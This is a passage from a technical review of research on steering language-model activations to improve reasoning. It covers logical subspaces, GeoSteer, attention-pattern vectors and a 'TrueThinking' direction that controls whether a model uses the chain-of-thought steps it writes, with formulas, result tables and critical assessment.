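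Steering also can't help the puzzle model in many of the ways it helps larger models. The puzzle model already writes steps for every puzzle, so a vector can't improve its score by starting a chain of thought, and it writes no ordinary prose in which a vector could lead to a better first word. The lack of any clear gain therefore fits the view that steering helps larger models mostly in these ways. But it is also possible that such a small model can't choose the next calculation well, so a vector would have no such ability to bring out.

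There is some evidence of the same problem outside toy models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports it for errors in medical language models. It also cites work on models that use software tools, in which a probe had an AUROC of 0.99 but the models still failed to act.

### Steering how the answer uses the reasoning

Three studies from 2026 report better answers or better reasoning in larger models. Only one uses fixed vectors, and it focuses on the moment when a reasoning model stops reasoning and writes its answer.

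In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of the reasoning the model attends to as it writes each token of the answer. They number positions in the reasoning from 0 to 1 and compute the average position

yᵢ = Σ pᵢⱼ tⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the share of attention that answer token i gives to reasoning token j, and tⱼ is that token's position. If a token gives 75 percent of its attention to position 0.2 and 25 percent to position 0.6, the average is 0.3.

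In correct solutions, this average usually moved forward through the reasoning as the answer progressed, and attention kept returning to a few important steps. Three people checked 50 correct and 50 incorrect GSM8K solutions from the distilled Llama model for this pattern and found it in 48 of the correct ones and 4 of the incorrect ones.

Chen and colleagues then scored solutions by how well they fit the pattern. They kept the best-scoring 80 percent of correct solutions and the worst-scoring 80 percent of incorrect ones, and took the difference in means. This gave one vector to add during the reasoning and another during the answer. For comparison, they also made ordinary vectors from correct and incorrect solutions without this selection. The table shows accuracy in percent without steering, with the ordinary vectors, and with the vectors from selected solutions. SVAMP is another set of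 simple arithmetic word problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 87.8 / 88.4 / 89.5 | 88.6 / 89.2 / 90.0 | 90.3 / 91.1 / 92.2 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 85.8 / 86.7 / 88.1 | 85.6 / 86.0 / 87.0 | 90.7 / 91.6 / 92.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 91.9 / 92.2 / 93.0 | 94.2 / 94.2 / 94.8 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 95.8 |

The ordinary vectors raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points and the selected ones by 1.5 points. With other ways of computing the vectors, the gain reached 2.6 points. The ordinary vectors are the closest match to the difference-in-means vectors in the ChainSearch experiment. A gain of 0.6 points in that experiment would be one or two answers, so the two results are compatible.

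The gain may come from making the model more confident in its most likely next token rather than from better use of the reasoning. On GSM8K, steering with the selected vectors also raised the Llama model's average confidence in that token from 82.8 to 84.1 percent. Chen and colleagues generated the answers by sampling, and Sinii and colleagues found that much of the gain from trained vectors under sampling comes from making the most likely token more probable. Repeating the test with greedy decoding would show how much of the gain remains. The main comparisons include other steering vectors but not random ones.

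### A logical subspace with 32 dimensions

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, looked for what a proof in ordinary English has in common with the same proof in logical symbols. They ran both versions through a model and averaged the activations over each proof. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions along which the two versions' activations were most strongly correlated. They kept 32 of these directions, which span a subspace.

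If P is the projection onto this subspace, the steered activation is

h′ = h + λ‖h‖ (Ph / ‖Ph‖)

This strengthens the part of the activation that lies in the subspace, so the direction of the added vector depends on the activation. Suppose the subspace consists of the first two of three coordinates, and λ = 0.1. The activation (3, 4, 12) has length 13, so the method adds (0.78, 1.04, 0). For (−3, 4, 12), it adds (−0.78, 1.04, 0).

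Steering raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11.0 points over a chain-of-thought prompt with greedy decoding, across four logic benchmarks and five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percent. A claim that doesn't follow from the facts counts as false in the closed version of ProofWriter and as unknown in the open version.

| Method | FOLIO | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter, closed | ProofWriter, open |
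|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 51.7 | 70.6 | 51.4 | 50.7 |
| Prompt with three examples | 60.6 | 72.4 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| Vote among three samples | 58.1 | 79.0 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Steering | 61.1 | 75.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the prompt with three examples beat steering in 11, lost in 8 and tied in one. Some of the improvement from steering probably comes from breaking loops, as with SEAL. In one example, the unsteered model kept repeating that it could not conclude anything and then gave the wrong answer. On PrOntoQA, steering cut an average of almost ten steps from the chains that had led to wrong answers, and any chain without an answer after 1,024 tokens counted as wrong.

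Evidence also suggests that the subspace itself matters. In Llama on PrOntoQA, random directions gave no systematic gain, and steering with a negative λ sharply lowered accuracy. The subspace found on PrOntoQA's artificial puzzles also raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points on the exam-style questions of LogiQA 2.0. On a commonsense test, accuracy hardly changed (65.2 percent before and 65.0 after).

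It is less clear that the subspace represents valid inference. The tokens that lay most strongly in it were names and properties, such as who the proof is about, and both versions of a proof share these anyway. The fraction of an activation's squared length in the subspace predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only about 0.65. This is the reverse of ChainSearch, where the directions predicted correctness very well but steering along them hardly helped.

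### Following a quality score

In *GeoSteer*, Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026) let the direction vary even more. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write good and flawed solutions to GSM8K problems and score the reasoning up to each step from 0 to 1. One small network f learned to compress an activation h into a shorter vector z, and another network R learned to predict the score from z. While a model writes its reasoning, GeoSteer computes

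g = J(h)ᵀ ∇R(z), h′ = h + βg/‖g‖

where J(h) is the Jacobian of f and β sets the size of the push. The vector g points in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. As with Wang and colleagues' classifier, this direction varies only because the networks are nonlinear.

Kazama and colleagues report average gains of 0.9 points in accuracy and 4.5 points in reasoning quality across four Qwen3 models. These averages match what you get by taking each model's best result among eight steering strengths (β), chosen on the test problems separately for each measure. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.3 to 84.9 percent, but the 4-billion-parameter model never beat its unsteered score of 90.6 percent. At the strongest steering, the smallest model's score fell from 60.0 to 28.7 percent.

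The measure of quality was how often GPT-4o preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one. Kazama and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to treat a correct final answer as the most important criterion, so this measure overlaps with accuracy. The predicted scores also followed similar curves for right and wrong solutions, so they conclude that the score mostly reflects whether the steps fit together locally. They did not compare GeoSteer with a fixed vector, and Fang and colleagues' main results don't include a fixed vector either, so neither study shows that a single direction would not have been enough.

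### Does the model use the steps it writes?

A correct step helps only if the model uses it to work out the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this by slightly changing the numbers in a step and asking for the final answer straight away. They recorded how much the change lowered the probability of the model's original answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. If N and S are the two differences, the score of the step is

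(|N| + |S|) / 2

The second test is useful for steps that repeat earlier work. Suppose changing such a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is then (0.01 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.205, although the first test alone would suggest the step hardly matters.

Most steps scored very low. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steps averaged about 0.03 on AIME problems, and only 6.4 percent scored above 0.3. A later version of the paper includes 2026 models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, far larger than those in most of this research. In one of them, Kimi-K2.6, more than 30 percent of the steps on MATH problems scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. They acknowledge that the score is approximate and may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

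They then computed a difference in means between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, which they call the TrueThinking direction. Adding it to every token of a step, at one layer, should make the model rely on that step, and subtracting it should make the model ignore the step. They tested this with steps that contained errors:

- In the engagement test, the model answers correctly despite the error. The researchers add the vector and count how often the answer becomes wrong.
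- In the disengagement test, the error has led the model to a wrong answer. They subtract the vector and count how often the answer becomes right.

The table shows the percentage of answers that changed in this way at the best layer, first for a random vector of the same length and then for the TrueThinking vector. All the TrueThinking vectors came from problems in AMC, another American maths competition. Nemotron is a model from Nvidia.

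| Model and problems | Engagement: random → TrueThinking | Disengagement: random → TrueThinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AMC | 4.0 → 55.0 | 26.9 → 55.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 2.0 → 49.8 | 30.2 → 69.2 |
| Qwen, AIME | 1.5 → 55.5 | 21.4 → 53.6 |
| Llama, AMC | 3.5 → 17.6 | 20.6 → 35.3 |
| Llama, MATH | 5.0 → 14.0 | 47.9 → 54.2 |
| Llama, AIME | 2.5 → 38.0 | 29.4 → 47.1 |
| Nemotron, AMC | 4.5 → 35.7 | 45.5 → 54.5 |
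| Nemotron, MATH | 21.5 → 59.5 | 44.6 → 56.3 |
| Nemotron, AIME | 6.5 → 39.0 | 76.5 → 91.2 |

The disengagement results look much less impressive when compared with the random vector's. Any disturbance can make a faulty step harder to use, and for Nemotron on AIME problems, the random vector alone restored 76.5 percent of the right answers. The engagement results differ much more from the random vector's. But the test counts any wrong answer as a success, so a vector that disrupts the model more than a random one would also score well. A stricter test would check whether the new answer follows from the altered numbers.

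Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption. Zhao and colleagues took cases in which the model wrote a correct check of its work but ignored it and followed earlier errors. Adding the vector to the check corrected up to about 51 percent of the answers. It also increased attention to the steered tokens by 193 percent on average, while subtracting the vector reduced attention by 32.3 percent. In the engagement test, multiplying attention to a step by 100 at one layer had less effect than the vector in eight of the nine rows.

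This is good evidence that one direction can influence whether a model uses a step, at least in the distilled Qwen model. But the direction doesn't distinguish right steps from wrong ones, since the engagement test works because the vector makes the model follow an error.

### How a brief push can last

If the model uses what it has written, a push at a single token can affect the whole answer. Later tokens can attend to the altered activations, or the push can change the next word, which becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

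A push in the last layer can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model writes next. Nwadike and colleagues had to leave this layer out of direct optimization because the text is fixed there, so the push has no effect on later tokens. When the model writes freely, the same push can still change the rest of the search.

A single word can greatly change the probability that a model writes a chain of thought. Suppose a model writes steps 95 percent of the time when its first word is "Let" and 2 percent of the time otherwise. If steering raises the probability of "Let" from 1 to 90 percent, the probability of a chain of thought rises from about 3 to 86 percent, even if the steering stops right after that word. Steering feature 8629 for one generation step could work this way.

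In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that steering a trait in a distilled Llama model worked less well when they held its chain of thought fixed than when they let the model rewrite it under steering. The rewritten chain alone kept part of the effect.

A push that leads to a wrong subtotal can also spoil every later step that uses it, unless the model notices and goes back. A fixed vector can therefore start a chain of thought much more easily than it can make the chain correct. Another step of working is a suitable continuation after "Let" for almost any problem, but the right calculation after 6 × 75 = 450 depends on the target and on which numbers are left.
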